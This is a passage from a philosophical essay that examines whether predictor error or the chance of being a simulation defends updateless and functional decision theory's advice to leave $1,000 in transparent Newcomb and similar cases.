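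If the commitment is justified by its good effects, it also covers fewer cases than UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it in Newcomb-like problems already under way. If the predictor examined the agent before she made the commitment, the commitment can't have helped to fill the box. A UDT agent leaves the $1,000 anyway. To do the same, an agent relying on a commitment would have to extend it to predictions already made, which its effects can't justify. This may seldom matter in practice, since hardly anyone has yet met a predictor who knew them well enough to predict such a choice.

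The series' case rests on more than loyalty. According to *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the full LessWrong view makes no sense without further metaphysical commitments, which the series also defends. A defender who wants to call it rational to leave the $1,000 still needs an argument of that kind, because commitment theory alone shows at most why an agent might want to become someone who leaves it, which the critics had already granted.

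## Do predictor error and simulation explain the verdict away?

Defenders of updateless theories can make the empty-box verdict look less damaging in two ways. They can appeal to the predictor's error, arguing that someone who would leave the $1,000 finds box B empty only when the predictor has made a mistake, so her loss should be weighted by the small probability it had beforehand. Or they can appeal to simulation, arguing that the agent who sees an empty box may be a model inside the predictor's computer, and that her choice may decide whether the real box contains the million. Online discussions often treat these as one argument, but defenders who appeal to error accept that the agent is standing in front of a real empty box and will lose $1,000 by leaving the money, while those who appeal to simulation deny that she can know this.

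### The predictor's mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares's version of transparent Newcomb never produces the verdict, but their "mechanical blackmail" case comes close. In that case, an FDT agent refuses to pay even though she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. She would pay only if such mistakes happened more than 0.1% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares give "0.011%" as an error rate at which she pays, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying. They seem to have meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100 on average.

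Likewise, being willing to leave the $1,000 when the box is empty costs the agent little on average, because she seldom has to do it. The critics can accept this arithmetic, but they deny that it should guide her once she has seen the empty box.

Abram Demski answers, in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by comparing the agent who meets the bomb in MacAskill's example to a gambler. Someone who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour has no reason to think she was wrong to take it, and Demski thinks the agent has no better grounds for complaint. Vaniver, a commenter who worked at the same institute as Demski, similarly argues that we don't call passengers morons for boarding a plane that crashed, because we judge them by what they knew when they boarded. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) repeats the comparison with approval.

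The gambler has already placed her stake and the passengers have already boarded, but the person at the empty box still has to choose. She is more like a passenger on a failing plane who finds a parachute under her seat. Boarding was reasonable, but that is no reason to leave the parachute behind. To make the cases match, a defender would have to add that the airline gives its soundest planes to passengers it predicts would refuse a parachute. Refusing would then be part of what makes flying safe, but the case would no longer be an ordinary gamble, and our ordinary views about gambling wouldn't tell us what to do.

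Vaniver also describes a bet in which the loser does have a choice about whether to pay. A predictor offers the agent a fair coin toss in which she wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't. He pays her winnings only if he predicts that she would pay after losing. An agent who would pay therefore gains 50 cents a toss on average, while one who would back out gains nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should keep her dollar if she loses.

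This is a better comparison than the plane, though it is close to counterfactual mugging and will persuade much the same people. It also shows that the bad case doesn't have to be rare. Here the loser pays half the time, even though the predictor has made no mistake. Likewise, under the both-cases rule, an updateless agent leaves the $1,000 even when the predictor errs 49% of the time. The policy is attractive because its gains outweigh its losses, however common the losses are. Dismissing the empty box as a freak event therefore misdescribes the theory. The theory already weighs the empty box by its prior probability, so an argument that does the same only restates it.

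The rarity of error may still distort our reactions to Bomb. Another commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 but carried a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning to death, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The empty-box case is almost the same as that version. If leaving the money still seems wrong there, a bias about tiny risks of horrible deaths can't explain why.

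Demski states the disagreement more precisely using game theory. An optimal strategy has the highest average payoff from the start of the game. A subgame-optimal strategy must also be the best way to continue from every later point, including points that a player following it would hardly ever reach. In a single-player game, UDT requires only that the strategy be optimal. The critics want it to be subgame-optimal as well, and the predictor's error rate doesn't help decide whether it should be.

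### Which earlier standpoint?

Demski's case for judging from the start depends on the earlier demand that whoever states a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it. Demski calls this account the problem's construction, and it is useful for two reasons. If a predictor who never errs uses the empty-box rule, an agent who would leave the $1,000 can never face an empty box, so a critic who describes her losing money there is describing something impossible. The construction also supplies the probabilities that an updateless theory needs, because nobody can say what UDT recommends without a filling rule and an error rate.

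But a critic can meet Demski's demand in full. If the predictor uses the empty-box rule and errs 1% of the time, then out of a hundred people who would leave the $1,000, on average one will find box B empty. We know she is there because the predictor erred, and we can still ask whether she should take the money. Meeting the demand gives us the information we need to apply the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is right.

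People who agree that an earlier standpoint should bind the agent also have to say which one, a difficulty the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised in 2021. She could go back to the moment before she saw the box, to her childhood, or to some state before she knew anything about the world. She may also never have been in the state the theory needs. Someone who walks in, sees an empty box and only then hears the rules never knew the rules without also knowing the contents. Somebody has to construct her "prior" by deciding which facts she should forget and which she should keep.

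The choice of standpoint can change the recommendation. Suppose that, long before today, the agent thought she was equally likely to meet either of two predictors. One uses the empty-box rule. The other gives the million only to people who would take the $1,000 if they met the first predictor and found the box empty. Both are right 99% of the time. Today she meets the first one and finds the box empty. Leaving the $1,000 is by far the better policy when judged from just before she looked, when she already knew which predictor it was. But from the earlier standpoint, either policy gives her the same overall chance of the million. Taking the $1,000 is then better by $5, which is $1,000 multiplied by the 0.5% chance that she meets the first predictor and he errs against her.

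Carlsmith doesn't think that giving up a guaranteed gain is a decisive objection to these theories, and is more troubled by how unclear their implications are. In most discussions of transparent Newcomb, the writer settles what they imply by stating an error rate and starting from the moment before the boxes come into view. That is a natural place to begin a puzzle, but it is less obvious why someone who now knows more should decide from that standpoint.

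### The agent as a simulation

A predictor might become so accurate by running a detailed simulation of the agent. Suppose the predictor applies the empty-box rule by showing the simulated agent an empty box and filling the real box if the simulated agent leaves the $1,000. If the simulation is good enough, the simulated agent thinks and sees the same things as the real one. An agent looking at an empty box then can't be sure whether she is real or simulated, so she can't be certain that leaving the money gains her nothing. This is an objection to the reductio's claim that she is certain of the payoffs.

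Even a follower of CDT should take the doubt seriously. Let s be her probability that she is the simulation, and suppose that she cares only about how much money the real agent ends up with. If she is the simulation, leaving the $1,000 causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she is real, leaving it costs $1,000. She should one-box when

s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

which holds when s is greater than 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If the predictor goes against the simulation's result 1% of the time, the threshold hardly moves.

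In this set-up, s should be much higher than that. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to each occasion on which someone in her position sees an empty box. If she is disposed to leave the $1,000, then in a hundred runs of the problem a hundred simulated agents and about one real agent see an empty box, so s is about 99%. If she is disposed to take it, a hundred simulated agents and ninety-nine real ones see an empty box, so s is about 50%. Either way, CDT tells her to leave the money, so a causal decision theorist can't use the verdict as an objection to UDT.

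Yudkowsky and Soares do not rest their case on the agent's doubt about whether she is part of the prediction. They do say that the FDT agent in effect has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind, and their agent remarks, on seeing a full box, that her body is only "maybe" carrying out the procedure she is running. But they allow the predictor's model to be a set of notes on scratch paper, which couldn't see a box. Their blackmail victim also refuses while knowing that the blackmailer has predicted wrongly, which she couldn't know if she thought she might be part of the prediction.

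Others brought the argument into the dispute over certain losses. One commenter on MacAskill's essay wrote that if the predictor simulates your reaction to the note in Bomb, you are "almost certainly a simulation" when you read it, and should take Left. Another also recommended Left, assuming that identical copies care about each other to some extent. In 2022 Dawn Drescher (not the Drescher who wrote *Good and Real*) applied the idea to transparent Newcomb in *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, arguing that CDT and EDT agents would both one-box if they considered that they might be simulated. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* does the same for the original puzzle with a closed box.

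The fullest version is *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, from August 2025. It compares Bomb to waking up in one of two identical white rooms after a coin toss. You may take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. It would be silly to ask whether you should take it given that the coin landed tails, since you can't know that it did. According to the post, MacAskill makes this mistake when he describes an agent who takes Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn, because she can't know that she isn't the simulation.

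### What does the simulation see, and whom does it care about?

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, found two difficulties with the simulation argument in a comment on MacAskill's essay. The first, raised earlier about Bomb, is that we have to know what the simulated agent sees, and this also applies to transparent Newcomb. A predictor who uses the full-box rule only needs to simulate the agent's response to a full box, so an agent who sees an empty one knows that she isn't in that simulation. The simulation argument then gives her no reason to leave the $1,000, and neither does UDT. Under the empty-box rule, the simulated agent does see an empty box, so an agent who sees one can't rule out being in the simulation, and UDT says to leave the money. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity in its version of Bomb by stating that the predictor forecast what you would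 do on seeing the bomb.

Dai's other difficulty is more serious. The calculation above assumed that the simulated agent wants the real one to be rich. Suppose instead that she is indexically selfish, meaning that she cares about what happens to herself but not to her copies. If she is simulated, the simulation ends as soon as she chooses, so she gets nothing either way. If she is real, two-boxing gets her $1,000. So she should two-box no matter how likely she is to be simulated. At s = 99%, taking the money is still worth $10 to her on average, and leaving it is worth nothing.

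UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness because it ranks whole histories of the world, and nothing in a history marks which person is the agent. Dai concludes that UDT in effect forces an agent to be altruistic towards her copies. He thinks this matters more for humans, who plausibly have indexically selfish values, than for AI systems, whose designers needn't give them such values.

Someone replied to Dai that even a selfish person would want to commit to taking Left before she opens her eyes and sees the bomb. Dai agreed, but pointed out that she can answer that she made no such commitment and that Right is now the rational choice given her values. He didn't know how to reply to her without showing that those values are wrong. The other commenter then suggested that she could adopt UDT from that moment on, with a utility function that counts only the copies who saw the bomb without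 having committed. Dai saw nothing incoherent in this, but said that she would then be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, no longer indexically, and might reasonably want to think for a long time before changing her values like that.

Other versions of the argument need the same assumption about what the agent wants. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes that a simulated agent would try to maximise her real counterpart's payoff, and admits that this may be where the theory fails. The problem is easy to miss in the white rooms because only one person is involved. Whichever room you are in, you are the one who gets the $10,000 or pays the fine, so a selfish person should take the box too. In transparent Newcomb, a simulated agent who leaves the $1,000 makes somebody else rich. The August 2025 post tries to close this gap by claiming that you are both the real agent and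 the simulated one, at different times. If that is true, selfishness gives you a reason to help the real agent, but the argument now depends on a substantial claim about personal identity.

### Predictors who don't simulate

A predictor may not need to simulate anyone. A commenter on the August 2025 post suggests changing Bomb so that the predictor works by "carefully analysing your brain" instead of running a simulation. FDT still recommends Left, because the prediction still depends on what the agent's decision procedure would do, but the agent now has no particular reason to think she might be a copy. Another commenter asks whether FDT needs the possibility of simulation to justify its recommendations and is told that it doesn't. If that answer is right, the simulation argument supports some of FDT's recommendations, but for different reasons than FDT gives.

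A predictor has to get only one choice right, and it can ignore most of what goes on in the agent's mind. If an agent has announced for years that she always follows UDT, for example, her choice is easy to predict from those announcements. This counts against the reply that any model accurate enough to predict a conscious being must itself be conscious, so that even brain analysis creates a second agent who sees the box.

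A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* gives a more radical reply. He or she argues that an agent can't infer that something is happening from seeing it happen, because "seeing it" is just what her algorithm does when given those observations, even if they never occur. On this view, the situation in Bomb may exist only in the predictor's imagination. Another commenter asks what a thought experiment could be about if the situation it describes isn't supposed to be real. With a 1% error rate, the empty box is real for about ten of every thousand people who would leave the $1,000 under the empty-box rule, and the theory has to advise them too.

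The critic can also stipulate that the agent knows she is real. The August 2025 post objects that this knowledge would affect her decision procedure and break its link with the simulation. That objection is fair if the predictor simulated someone who lacked the knowledge, because the simulated agent was in a different situation. An updateless agent who knows she is real can then take the $1,000 without having reduced her chance of a full box. The objection fails if the predictor worked out, without simulating her, what she would do if she saw an empty box and knew she was real. Her willingness to leave the money in that situation is what would have earned her the million, so UDT tells her to leave it.
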